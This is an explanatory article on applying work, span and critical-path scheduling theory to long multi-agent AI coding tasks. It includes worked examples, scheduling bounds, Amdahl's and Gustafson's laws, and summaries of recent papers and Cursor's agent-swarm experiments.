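# Work versus span: critical-path analysis of long AI agent tasks

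## What work, span and the critical path are

Critical-path analysis works out how long a job of many steps will take and which steps determine that time. Engineers at a chemical company and planners on a missile programme developed it in the late 1950s. Computer scientists later arrived at much the same mathematics when they wanted to know how much faster a program could run on many processors. Both groups distinguish a job's work from its span. The work is the total effort the job takes, however many people or machines share it. The span is the longest chain of steps in which each step must wait for the one before it. Enough workers can quickly finish a job with a lot of work and a short span, but extra workers don't speed up a job that is one long chain.

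Work and span also describe long AI agent tasks. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it uses tools, for example to edit a file or run a test, and reads the results before continuing. An instance is one running copy of a model, and each instance has its own context, the text it can use when choosing its next step. When several agents share a job, one usually acts as the orchestrator and assigns the parts, and each subagent does one part. When calculating work and span, we count each agent as one worker that does one step at a time.

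### The porting example

Both measures start from a dependency graph, which shows the steps of a job with an arrow from each step to every step that needs its result. For example, a team might want agents to port a program to another programming language. An agent must first spend 2 hours defining the interfaces, meaning exactly how the program's parts will call one another. Agents can then port six modules independently, at 3 hours each. Once all six are ready, an agent integrates them (2 hours) and then tests the whole program (2 hours).

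The work, written T1 because it is the time one worker needs, is the sum of all the durations:

T1 = 2 + (6 × 3) + 2 + 2 = 24 hours

The span, written T∞ because it is the time needed with unlimited workers, is the duration of the longest dependent chain. That chain runs through the interfaces, any one module, integration and testing:

T∞ = 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 9 hours

A critical path is a chain of dependent steps whose total duration equals the span. The porting job has six of them, one through each module. Work divided by span is the parallelism of the job, here 24/9 or about 2.67, and no number of agents can finish the job more than 2.67 times as fast as one agent does. (Amdahl's law, which divides a job into a fraction that workers can share and a fraction that they cannot, is a coarser version of the same limit.)

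The longest chain is easy to find by eye among nine steps but very hard to find among a thousand, so planners make two passes through the graph. The forward pass finds the earliest time each step can start. A step with no prerequisites starts at hour 0, and any other step starts when its last prerequisite finishes. In the porting job, the interfaces finish at hour 2, all six modules can run from hour 2 to hour 5, integration runs from hour 5 to hour 7, and testing runs from hour 7 to hour 9. The last step finishes at hour 9, so the span is 9 hours.

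The backward pass begins from that figure and gives each step's latest start, the latest hour at which it can begin without delaying the whole job. Testing must end by 9, so it must start by 7. Integration must then start by 5, each module by 2 and the interfaces by 0. When several steps need the same result, it must be ready by the earliest of their latest starts. The slack of a step is its latest start minus its earliest start.

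| Step | Duration (h) | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix interfaces | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Port a module (each of six) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrate | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Test | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Every step has zero slack, so even with unlimited agents, delaying any step by an hour delays the finish by an hour. Slack appears when the modules take different amounts of time. If one of them took only 1 hour, the work would drop to 22 hours while the span stayed at 9. That module could start at any time between hour 2 and hour 4, so an agent that started it at hour 2 could get stuck for two hours without delaying the finish.

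Steps on the same chain share their slack, however. Suppose an agent also has to spend an hour documenting the short module before integration. The passes then give the module and its documentation 1 hour of slack each, but a one-hour delay in the module uses up the slack for both. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, set out both passes and called the slack in the table total float. They used the term free float for the delay that a step can absorb without pushing back the earliest start of the next step. The short module has a free float of zero once documentation follows it.

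### Finishing time with a limited number of workers

Both passes assume that a worker is free whenever a step becomes ready. Kelley and Walker acknowledged this. In one of their cases, the schedule required 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the jobs to the smaller crew lengthened the critical path by about 20%.

Work and span together limit the finishing time for any number of workers. Write TP for the time that P workers take. Then:

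TP ≥ T1/P  and  TP ≥ T∞

P workers can finish at most P hours of work in an hour, so a job takes at least its work divided by P. The steps of a critical path cannot overlap, so the job also takes at least its span. The two bounds are equal when P equals the parallelism. In the porting job, work therefore sets the tighter limit for one or two agents, and span sets it for three or more.

An upper bound needs a condition on the schedule: no worker sits idle while a step is ready to start. Any schedule that meets the condition, in whatever order the workers take the steps, satisfies

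TP ≤ (T1 − T∞)/P + T∞

The proof uses an argument from Graham's *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966). Graham showed that every such schedule contains a chain of dependent steps such that whenever any worker is idle, another worker is running a step of that chain. He builds the chain backwards from the step that finishes last, looking for the most recent moment before that step started when some worker was idle. The idle worker did not take the step, so the step was not ready, and something it depends on must have been running at that moment. If all its unfinished prerequisites had been waiting too, at least one of them would have been ready, and the idle worker would have taken it. Graham adds the running step to the chain and repeats the search from its start until no earlier idle moment remains.

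The rest is counting. The chain lasts at most T∞ hours, so the schedule has at most T∞ hours in which anyone is idle. In each of those hours at most P − 1 workers are idle, because one is busy with the chain. Idle time therefore adds up to at most (P − 1) × T∞. Between them the P workers spend P × TP hours, and every one of those hours is either work or idleness:

P × TP ≤ T1 + (P − 1) × T∞

Dividing both sides by P gives the bound.

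With three agents on the porting job, the lower bounds are 24/3 = 8 hours and 9 hours, so the job takes at least 9. The upper bound is (24 − 9)/3 + 9 = 14 hours. In the actual schedule, one agent fixes the interfaces by hour 2, three agents port three modules by hour 5 and the remaining three by hour 8, and one agent finishes integration by hour 10 and testing by hour 12. No schedule is shorter, because three agents need at least 6 hours for the 18 hours of porting, and the steps before and after it take another 6. Six agents can port all the modules at once and finish the job in 9 hours. A hundred agents also take 9 hours, with 94 of them idle throughout.

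Another job with the same 24 hours of work and 9-hour span can reach either end of the range from 9 to 14 hours, depending on which steps start first. Suppose it has one 9-hour step and fifteen 1-hour steps, none of which depends on another. If three agents do the short steps first, they finish them in 5 hours, and then one agent spends 9 hours on the long step while the others wait, so the job takes 14 hours. If one agent starts with the long step, the other two finish the short steps in 8 hours, and the job takes 9 hours.

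Graham proved that with P workers, the worst order takes at most 2 − 1/P times as long as the best, which is 1.67 times for three workers. This follows from the bounds above, since even the best schedule takes at least T1/P and at least T∞. He also found that when workers follow a fixed priority list, adding a worker, shortening some of the steps or removing a dependency can make the job take longer. Going from three workers to four can lengthen the job by up to half in the worst case. There is always another list that avoids the slowdown from an added worker, but someone has to find it.

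An orchestrator can easily break the condition about idle workers. Suppose the six modules take 5, 1, 1, 5, 3 and 3 hours, still 18 in total, and the orchestrator sends out the first three, waits for all of them to finish, and only then sends out the rest. The modules take 5 + 5 = 10 hours and the whole job takes 16. The span is now 11 hours, so the upper bound for three agents is about 15.3 hours, which this schedule exceeds. An orchestrator that gave each agent a new module as soon as it finished its previous one would finish the job in 13 hours.

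### Where the ideas come from

*The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) dates the beginnings of the critical path method to December 1956, when the chemical company DuPont was exploring whether computers could help schedule large engineering projects. Remington Rand, the maker of the UNIVAC computer, assigned Kelley to the question, and Walker represented DuPont. Planners at the time tended to settle sequence, durations and costs all at once. Kelley and Walker had them state which jobs must happen, and in what order, before anyone assigned times to the jobs.

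Their first live test covered the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which a team of engineers broke down into 393 jobs. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. The team calculated that the project could finish two months earlier at no extra cost, or four months earlier for a 1% increase in variable direct cost, because only the critical jobs needed speeding up. DuPont did not run the project by these schedules, so it did not realize the savings.

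The maintenance shutdowns at DuPont's Louisville works are better evidence. The average shutdown there fell from 125 hours to 93 after planners switched to the method, a drop Kelley and Walker attributed mainly to the better analysis. But they were reporting on their own invention and did not compare the plant with one that had kept the old way of planning.

The U.S. Navy started a parallel project in January 1958 to keep track of its Polaris missile programme, which involved about 3,000 contractors and agencies by Kelley and Walker's account. The project produced PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. According to Weaver's *History of Scheduling* (2014), PERT ran 6 to 12 months behind the DuPont method, but the PERT team coined the term "critical path".

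PERT differs from the DuPont method mainly in how it treats uncertainty. For each step, the planners ask people who know the work for an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration, then calculate a mean and a variance from the three estimates. The U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) explains why research needs this. Its planners were scheduling intellectual as well as physical activity, had little experience with similar work, and had to keep changing the plan because results were unpredictable.

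Graham came to the subject from computing. His model has identical processors and a set of tasks of known length, some of which must wait for others. He stated his result as a ratio between schedule lengths. *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (Brent, 1974) gives the form with T1 and T∞ in a lemma, for operations that all take one unit of time. If a computation has q operations (T1) and takes t steps with enough processors (T∞), then p processors can do it in time t + (q − t)/p.

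Brent's proof is shorter than Graham's because he simulates the unlimited machine one step at a time. On p processors, a step with s operations takes s/p time units, rounded up, and rounding adds at most (p − 1)/p of a unit per step. Counted in hours, the porting job's unlimited schedule has nine steps, three with six operations and six with one. Three processors need two hours for each six-operation step and one for each of the others, so the job takes 12 hours, within the bound of 9 + 15/3 = 14.

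Brent wanted the lemma only to show how fast several processors can evaluate an arithmetic expression. The general framework goes back to Shiloach and Vishkin (1982), in *An O(n² log n) Parallel MAX-FLOW Algorithm*. They described an algorithm as a series of parallel rounds, as if processors were unlimited, and left the assignment of operations to actual processors for a later step that uses a result like Brent's. In this literature, span is often called depth. Vishkin (2010), in *Thinking in Parallel*, stresses that the framework is a convenience for programmers and not a description of any machine, and he lists what it leaves out: synchronization, reliability, data locality, the connections between machines, and contention over communication.

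### Assumptions that agents may break

The two passes require the planner to know every step beforehand. This objection came up early at DuPont, since nobody could tell exactly what a reactor needed until it was opened. Kelley and Walker found that most shutdown jobs recurred every time and that the slack in the non-critical jobs could absorb the surprises. Long agent tasks are often closer to the Navy's situation. An agent hunting for a bug learns its next step from the result of the last one, so the full graph exists only when the job is over. The planner may also have missed a dependency, for instance between two modules that look independent but write to the same file.

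Durations are also uncertain, and planning with averages makes the plan too optimistic. Kelley and Walker made this criticism of PERT. Suppose each module takes either 2 or 4 hours with equal probability, so the average is still 3. With six agents, integration must wait for the slowest module. All six finish in 2 hours only once in 64 cases, so the porting stage takes 3.97 hours on average and the whole job takes 9.97 hours instead of 9. The more steps run in parallel, the more likely it is that at least one runs late. An agent may also fail at a step outright, which the model doesn't account for.

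Brent says he ignores the time for accessing data and for communication between processors. This is a large omission for agents. A subagent starts without knowing what the other agents have learned, so it has to read before it can begin, and the orchestrator has to write instructions and check the results. If each of the six subagents spends half an hour reading the interfaces and the surrounding code before it ports anything, the work of the porting job rises from 24 hours to 27 and the span from 9 to 9.5. A single agent that settled the interfaces itself would not need most of that reading time. The work of a job therefore depends on how many agents share it, whereas T1 in the formulas is a fixed number.

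Finally, these models treat workers as interchangeable. *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints* (Garey and Graham, 1975) describes the standard model as a fixed number of identical abstract processors, and makes it more realistic by limiting the other resources that tasks need. Agents can differ from one another and can also compete for resources. The instance that has just fixed the interfaces will probably port a module faster than a fresh instance, and an orchestrator may give some of the parts to a smaller and cheaper model. If the six modules also need the same test machine, the six agents will spend part of their time queuing for it, and the job will take longer than 9 hours even though the steps and dependencies in the graph are correct.

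## Finding which steps depend on which

The porting job came with its dependency graph already drawn. In a real job someone has to work the graph out, and a single missed arrow can change the span by hours. Suppose the second module uses the first module's data model, meaning the way the first module represents the program's records, so nobody can port the second module until the first is ready. The work is still 24 hours, but the longest chain now runs through two modules:

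T∞ = 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12 hours

Parallelism falls from 2.67 to 2 (24/12). Each of the other four modules gains 3 hours of slack, and the job has one critical path instead of six.

The delay caused by the extra arrow depends on the number of agents. Six agents now need 12 hours instead of 9. Three agents already needed 12 hours because they ported the modules in two batches of three. They still need 12 if the first module goes into the first batch and the second module into the second, but they need 15 if the first module has to wait for the second batch.

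### Drawing the graph

The planner first chooses the size of a step. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts each exchange between an agent and its environment as one step, which suits analyzing a finished run. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) counts a whole file of code as one step, which suits dividing a job among agents. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Parallel subagents*, give a useful test for a step that an orchestrator wants to hand out. Someone must be able to name the step's output and the point where that output merges with the rest of the work, so "Fix the compiler" fails.

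Large steps hide parallelism. In the reworked porting job, the second module needs only the data model from the first module. If the data model takes 1 hour and the rest of the first module takes 2, splitting the first module after the data model lets the second module start at hour 3 and reduces the span from 12 hours to 10.

Small steps also have a drawback, because they create more arrows between agents, and each arrow means that one agent has to read what another produced. Yang and colleagues add the length of the longest chain, counting the queue of files each agent works through, to a weighted total of the context that has to pass between agents. Giving each agent a larger group of files reduces that context but lengthens the queues. Splitting a step therefore makes sense when another step is waiting for only part of its result, or when two agents could do the halves at the same time.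 Otherwise, the split mostly adds reading.

Next, the planner lists what each step reads and writes. The UT Austin slides borrow a test from concurrent programming, which treats two steps as independent if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes, though both may read the same file. For example, one agent can fix a parser while another edits the documentation, but an agent can't safely write tests against an interface file while another is changing it. The lists should cover more than files. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system that makes coding agents declare their planned edits before they start, and the declarations can also cover database schemas, configuration and agreed interfaces.

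The arrows run from each step that writes something to the steps that read it. If the program already exists, software can extract many of these arrows from the code, because each file lists the files it imports. For a program that doesn't exist yet, Yang and colleagues have a language model read the requirements and outline every file, listing the names it will define and the files it will import. Each import becomes an arrow. The schedule then depends on a model's guess about unwritten code, but the guess can be good enough to use. On two sets of projects, agents working from these graphs finished 1.81 and 2.10 times as fast on average as a sequential version and passed more tests.

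Yang and colleagues also found that a few hub files have far more arrows than the others. Nearly everything imports the shared constants and schemas, and the top-level files import nearly everything. The porting job has one hub of each kind, the interfaces at the start and integration at the end.

Finally, the planner tries to remove each arrow by asking what the later step takes from the earlier one. Yuan and colleagues define a later step as dependent on an earlier one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's context lowers the expected value of the later action by more than a set threshold. Nobody can measure that value directly, so in practice a person or a model has to judge. *ParaAgent* (2026) includes instructions for a model that judges pairs of tool calls. The judge may mark a firm dependency only if it can name the input that the later call requires and the output that supplies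 it. For example, two calls that both use a city name from the user are independent, but a call that requires coordinates depends on the call that must look them up. The judge also has a category for calls that usually happen in a certain order but don't need to, and a planner can delete the arrows between them.

Some correct arrows are redundant. In the porting job, an arrow from the interfaces straight to testing would be correct, but the chain through the modules and integration already enforces that order, so deleting the arrow would not change the schedule.

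### Four kinds of dependency

One step can depend on another for different reasons, and the reason determines how the planner should draw the arrow between them. The simplest case is a step that needs another step's result, which fixes the arrow's direction. For example, an agent setting up a cloud server can't start the server until the network exists, and a later command may need an identifier that only the earlier command returns.

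When two steps edit the same file, either can go first, but they can't safely run at the same time. Suppose two of the ported modules each have to add an entry to one shared registration file. An ordinary dependency graph can't show this constraint, so the planner must either pick an order and draw an arrow for it, or treat the file as a limited resource of the kind Garey and Graham studied. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an extreme case at Cursor, which makes a code editor built around AI agents. Agents coordinated through one shared file and had to lock it before each update. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock.

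Giving each agent its own copy of the code removes the lock, but the conflict reappears when someone merges the copies.

Two steps can also depend on the same undecided design question. Suppose one agent stores dates as text and another stores them as numbers. They edit different files, so their read and write lists don't overlap, but their modules won't work together. The graph is missing a step for deciding the date format, with an arrow to each module. In the porting job, the interfaces step was meant to settle such questions, but it left the data model undecided, so the second module had to wait for the first.

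The remaining kind is a wait for a check or an approval. If a person takes an hour to approve the interfaces before the agents start porting, the agents sit idle and the porting job's span grows by an hour. The delay gets worse when many steps need the same checker. In a project to build a web browser, Cursor had a single integrator agent check and merge the output of hundreds of workers. According to Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, the integrator became a bottleneck and Cursor removed it. A planner should draw each check as a step with its own duration and include the time that steps spend queuing for the same checker.

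### Why transcripts show too many arrows and plans too few

A single agent does one step at a time, so the transcript of an earlier run is one long chain. A planner who treated every step in it as dependent on the one before would conclude that the span equals the work. *GRADE* (2026) keeps two layers in its graphs for this reason, one for the order in which steps ran and one for what each step relied on.

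*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that fixes a login bug and updates the documentation in ten steps. Two searches can run in parallel, each followed by reading the file it found. An analysis needs both files. Two alternative patches and the documentation update can all start after the analysis, then the tests run, and a report ends the job. A single agent's transcript would show ten steps in a row, but the longest chain of dependent steps has six: search, read, analyse, patch, test, report. If the steps take equally long, parallelism is 10/6, or about 1.67. The tests need only one of the two patches. The forward pass from the previous section can't represent this because it makes every step wait for all of its prerequisites. The planner would have to let the tests start as soon as either patch finishes.

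Several transcripts of the same job contain more information about its dependencies than one does. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats each successful transcript as one of the many orders that the true dependencies allow. When agents set up a cloud server, some create the virtual switch before the security group and others do the reverse, so neither step needs the other. A statistical model infers the dependencies from all the transcripts together.

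The method works only if the order of steps varies enough between transcripts. Li and colleagues tested it on six cloud set-up jobs of 5 to 12 steps, for which cloud architects had drawn the correct graphs. They measured the match with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and invented arrows. F1 was 0.41 when 80% of the independent pairs of steps appeared in both orders, and 0.87 when 90% did. Agents repeat routine jobs like these many times, but an agent that tracks down a particular bug leaves only one transcript, so someone has to judge the arrows one by one.

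Li and colleagues keep doubtful arrows because an unnecessary arrow somewhat reduces parallelism, while a missing one lets a step start too early and fail. They recommend keeping any arrow to which the model gives a probability of at least a third. On a genomics workflow of 41 steps, their graph had 20 unnecessary arrows and 4 missing ones.

Written plans have the opposite problem, because a plan contains only the dependencies that its writer thought of. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared a single coding agent with an agent that could delegate to subagents, on jobs that rebuild a whole program. One extra case was an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries have to call back into the core's call stack, its record of which functions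 are running, but no agent had provided a way to do that. The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of them needed the call stack. Lyu and colleagues ran each setup only once on this job, so the size of the gap may be partly due to luck, but the missing interface is clear.

Some dependencies show up only when an agent edits code that the rest of the program depends on. Lyu and colleagues could trace the cause of 22 breaks in their longest multi-agent runs, and 15 came from such edits, compared with 15 of 27 for single agents. In one run, agents were rebuilding a compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts. The main agent added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern that appears in every import line. It then ran 27 tests of its own, all on one-line programs, and none revealed the problem.

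Suppose the plan for the porting job leaves out the arrow. Six agents start all six modules at hour 2, and the agent on the second module invents its own data model. Integration exposes the mismatch at hour 7. An agent ports the second module again by hour 10, the second integration ends at hour 12, and testing ends at hour 14. With the arrow, the job would have finished at hour 12 and taken 24 hours of work instead of 29.

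Drawing an arrow for every possible dependency is safer but can leave nothing to run in parallel. Nikolaev's system separates the edits an agent will make from those it might make. He tested it on six pairs of coding tasks. When the system treated every possible edit as definite, it ran the tasks in each pair in sequence, and all six pairs passed. When it left possible edits open until an agent attempted one, three pairs started in parallel, but only three of the six passed. Without the system, two pairs passed when agents worked in parallel. Nikolaev calls the sample too small for comparisons. The results support this, because only four pairs passed when run in sequence without the system, compared with six with it.

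### Graphs that agents discover during the job

Debugging and research jobs rarely repeat themselves as DuPont's maintenance shutdowns did, so nobody can draw the arrows beyond the next few steps.

The planner can still analyse the steps it knows about. If 5 hours have passed and the longest known chain of remaining steps takes 3 hours, the job will finish no earlier than hour 8, provided all the known steps are necessary. Newly discovered steps can make that time later but not earlier. Parallelism is harder to predict, because the next result may reveal six independent bugs or a single bug that blocks everything. The planner has to repeat the passes as results come in.

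In this kind of job, even the amount of work is uncertain. Suppose a crash has three equally likely causes and an agent needs an hour to test each. The tests add up to 3 hours of work with a span of 1 hour, which suggests that three agents would give a speedup of 3. But a single agent would stop when it found the cause, after 2 hours on average, so the expected speedup is 2 and an average of one of the three parallel tests is unnecessary.

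Which arrows to keep also depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) shortens transcripts for use as training data. It keeps an arrow only where one round produced something concrete, such as a number or a web address, that a later round used to reach the answer. It drops the arrow between two searches if the agent only remarked that the first was unhelpful and tried another. That is right in hindsight, because both searches could have run at once. But the agent may not have thought of the second search until the first one failed, so a planner who wants to know how fast the job could have gone should keep the arrow.

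*ASCon* (2026), which looks for the step that caused a failure, uses a looser rule and also draws an arrow from any step that set the goal or constraints for a later one. These arrows help find the cause, but most hardly affect a schedule because stating a goal takes almost no time.

Yuan and colleagues use prediction to deal with the unfinished graph. They want to divide a run at bridge edges, which are single arrows joining two otherwise separate parts, but nobody can be sure which arrows are bridge edges until the run is over. After each step, their system, SAIGE, estimates which later steps will need the result, and it starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge.

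With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE solved 75.5% of command-line tasks, compared with 76.7% for a single agent and between 67% and 71% for three other multi-agent systems. On everyday assistant tasks, SAIGE scored 71.8 and the single agent scored 53.6. Cautious prediction therefore avoided most of the drop in performance on tightly connected jobs and kept the benefit on loosely connected ones. But the parent agent waits while its subagent works, so the benefit probably comes from smaller contexts rather than from running steps in parallel.

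Early in Cursor's browser project, Lin had an agent plan a dependency graph of the major work in advance, then started agents on the parts that could run in parallel. The agents got more done, but the results were not much better, partly because they had no way to report problems with the project as a whole. In the later design, each worker hands back its findings and concerns along with its code, and the agent that assigned the task uses them to revise the plan.

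### Cursor's SQLite experiment

In July 2026 Cursor published a comparison between that kind of agent swarm and a redesigned one (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Each swarm had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access. Planner agents divided the goal into parts, and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor ran both systems with the same four combinations of models and the same time budget, then graded the results on millions of database queries from a test suite the agents didn't know about.

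All the figures are the company's own. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* repeated them without independent testing.

The old system had two main problems. Planners that didn't know about each other sometimes built the same component twice in different ways, which Lin calls split-brain design. Workers also kept making conflicting edits to the same files, and then tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. The clearest comparison comes from the runs in which the model Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the coding. The last row covers all four combinations of models.

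| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts (Grok 4.5) | over 70,000 in about two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file (Grok 4.5) | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages (Grok 4.5) | 54 | 9 |
| Test score at four hours (all combinations) | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |

In the old Grok run, 1,173 agents touched the most contested file, and three of the 54 packages were separate SQL packages. Cursor paused the run before the two-hour mark because conflicts were piling up faster and faster. The old system made 68,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) in its first two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace. Much of the improvement came from agents making fewer changes, so conflicts per commit probably fell much less than total conflicts did.

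The new system beat the old one with every combination of models, and all its runs eventually passed the whole suite. Some of the old system's runs also passed all or nearly all of it. With Fable 5 as planner, both systems reached 100%, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one 9,908. The missed dependencies mainly slowed the old system and made it duplicate code, and had less effect on its final score.

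Several of Cursor's changes correspond to particular kinds of dependency. Planners now make design decisions themselves so that they are settled early, and Cursor's prompts require planners to ensure that no two parts of the job decide the same question. Planners record the decisions in shared documents, and the compiler checks that any code relying on a decision cites the document. If two planners contradict each other anyway, another agent merges the documents.

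A neutral agent now resolves merge conflicts between workers. Workers can also flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller modules.

Cursor also let agents break shared core code on purpose. The agent making the change left a comment explaining it, and code that relied on the old design then failed to compile. Each agent that hit one of these errors read the comment and updated its own part, so the compiler in effect found dependencies that the planners had missed.

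Cursor made these changes together, along with a new version control system, extra reviewing agents and a shared folder of notes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Lin describes only one old run and one new run for each combination of models.

### Signs that the graph is wrong

Some merge conflicts are normal, and even Cursor's new system had hundreds. Conflicts that keep occurring in the same file, or become more frequent as the job goes on, mean that the steps involved are less independent than the plan assumed.

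Duplicated components usually mean nobody settled a design question before the agents started working separately. Three packages for the same purpose or a package count that keeps climbing are easy to spot. Code that only converts one agent's data format into another's is a less obvious sign.

Sometimes many agents get stuck on one failure. When Cursor required the browser's code to be fully correct before every commit, a single typo could halt the whole swarm. Agents left their own tasks to fix it and interfered with one another's repairs. At Anthropic, sixteen agents building a C compiler all hit the same bug at one stage. Until someone fixes such a bug, every other step depends on the repair, so the parallelism is 1 however many agents are running.

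When one step makes another step's finished work useless and an agent has to repeat it, this can reveal a missing arrow in the dependency graph from the first step to the second. Nikolaev's system tracks this for declared dependencies. When an agent changes something that another step relied on, the system marks that step and everything built on it as stale. Tests that passed but fail after an edit elsewhere are similar evidence, and they matter because such an edit may not cause a merge conflict.

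An unnecessary arrow only leaves agents idle, waiting for a result they won't use. The planner can find such an arrow afterwards by checking whether the step that waited used anything from the step it waited for.

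## Predicting the finishing time for a given number of agents

A planner who has the dependency graph can use work and span to estimate a range for the finishing time, such as 9 to 14 hours for three agents on a job like the porting example. Many people use a simpler formula, Amdahl's law. It requires only one fact about the job, the serial share of the work, which one worker has to do while everyone else waits.

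### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the serial part of a program limits how much extra processors can help. Write s for the serial share of the work. Amdahl's law assumes that the other workers wait during the serial part and that P workers then split the rest perfectly evenly:

TP = s × T1 + (1 − s) × T1/P

speedup = T1/TP = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/P)

As P grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. In an example from University of Washington course notes, a job that is 10% serial can never run more than 10 times as fast.

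Lecture slides from UT Austin present Amdahl's law as a special case of the speedup bound T1/T∞, in which the parallel part consists of very many tiny, independent steps. The longest chain is then the serial part plus one tiny step, so the span is practically s × T1, where s is the serial fraction of the work, and the parallelism is about 1/s.

The finishing time follows from the count of idle hours behind Graham's bound. Exactly P − 1 workers are idle during the serial part and nobody is idle during the parallel part, so the idle time is exactly (P − 1) × s × T1:

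P × TP = T1 + (P − 1) × s × T1

Dividing by P gives Amdahl's formula.

In the porting example, the interfaces, integration and testing are serial and take 6 of the 24 hours, so Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 4. This assumes that any number of agents can share the 18 hours of porting. In the graph, one agent ports each module and needs 3 hours for it, so the task takes at least 9 hours and the maximum speedup is 2.67.

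| Agents | Amdahl's law (h) | Shortest real schedule (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 9 |

The law is exact when the six modules divide evenly among the agents. Four or five agents still need two batches of modules, just as three do, and agents beyond the sixth have nothing to port.

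Amdahl's law can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that nothing else happens during the serial part. Suppose a job has a chain of ten 1-hour steps and ten independent 1-hour steps. Half of the work is serial, so the law gives a speedup of 1.33 for two agents. But one agent can work through the chain while the other does the independent steps, so both finish after 10 hours, a speedup of 2.

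In *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?*, Leiserson complains that many authoritative books and articles cite Amdahl's law without mentioning work and span, which he considers more general and more precise. The law is useful for a rough estimate before anyone has drawn the task graph. Once the graph exists, the planner can schedule it directly without deciding which hours count as serial.

### When the job grows with the number of agents

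Amdahl's law keeps the job fixed and adds workers. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger jobs, so he kept the running time fixed instead. Write r for the share of the running time on P workers that is serial. One worker would need the same time for the serial part but P times as long for the rest, so the speedup is:

speedup = r + (1 − r) × P

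With six agents, the porting job runs for 9 hours, of which 6 are serial, so r is 2/3 and the speedup is 2/3 + 6/3 = 2.67. This matches the earlier figure because the run is the same. The two laws give different speedups when the job grows. With 60 modules and 60 agents, the job would still take 9 hours, but one agent would need 186 hours, so the speedup would be 20.7.

That result depends on the serial part staying at 6 hours, which is doubtful because integration may take longer with more modules. If each module still takes 20 minutes to integrate, as with six modules, 60 modules take 20 hours. The job then takes 27 hours and the speedup is 7.6. The speedup stays below 10 however many modules and agents the planner adds.

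*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both laws to people who direct agents. In its model, the serial part is the share of a task that is new enough to need human judgement. More agents can't finish a very novel task much sooner, but they can complete a larger number of routine tasks in the same time. The paper's simulations show what follows from these assumptions but don't test them on real projects.

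A planner therefore has to ask whether more useful work is available. Amdahl's reasoning applies to a team porting one program, because the job is fixed, while a team with a long backlog of unrelated bugs can use Gustafson's.

### Coordination overhead

Both formulas leave out coordination overhead, the effort needed only because several agents share a job, such as relearning what another agent already knows, exchanging messages, merging changes and waiting. Suppose each of six subagents on the porting job needs an extra hour to relearn the code. The job then takes 10 hours and 30 agent-hours (running time summed over all agents), while one agent takes 24 of each. The speedup falls from 2.67 to 2.4, and the team uses a quarter more compute than one agent. If the agent that fixed the interfaces also ports one module, it has nothing to relearn, so the job needs only 29 agent-hours but still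 takes 10 hours.

Relearning takes each agent the same time however large the team is, but other overhead grows with the team. Frederick Brooks made this point about human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Suppose the program has 24 modules that each take 3 hours to port, and each agent spends 15 minutes handling the changes from each of the others. Twelve agents port two modules each in 6 hours and spend another 2.75 hours on one another's changes. With the 6 serial hours, the job takes 14.75 hours. Twenty-four agents port one module each in 3 hours but spend 5.75 hours on one another's changes, so they also finish in 14.75 hours. The larger team uses 216 agent-hours, compared with 111 for the smaller one.

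*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes scripted scenarios in which 2 to 32 agents rewrite one file at the same time. The number of merge conflicts was always one less than the number of agents. This probably just reflects how the scenarios work, since the first change merges cleanly and each later one collides. Software that warned agents about conflicts didn't help when they edited simultaneously, because the warning arrived after the edit. A planner that never scheduled the colliding edits together had no conflicts. Avoiding a collision this way usually adds an arrow to the graph, which reduces merging but may lengthen the span.

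*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes another remedy, which is to limit which agents communicate directly. If 24 agents all communicate directly, they form 276 pairs. If they communicate only through an orchestrator, there are 24 connections, but the orchestrator may become a bottleneck, as Cursor's integrator did.

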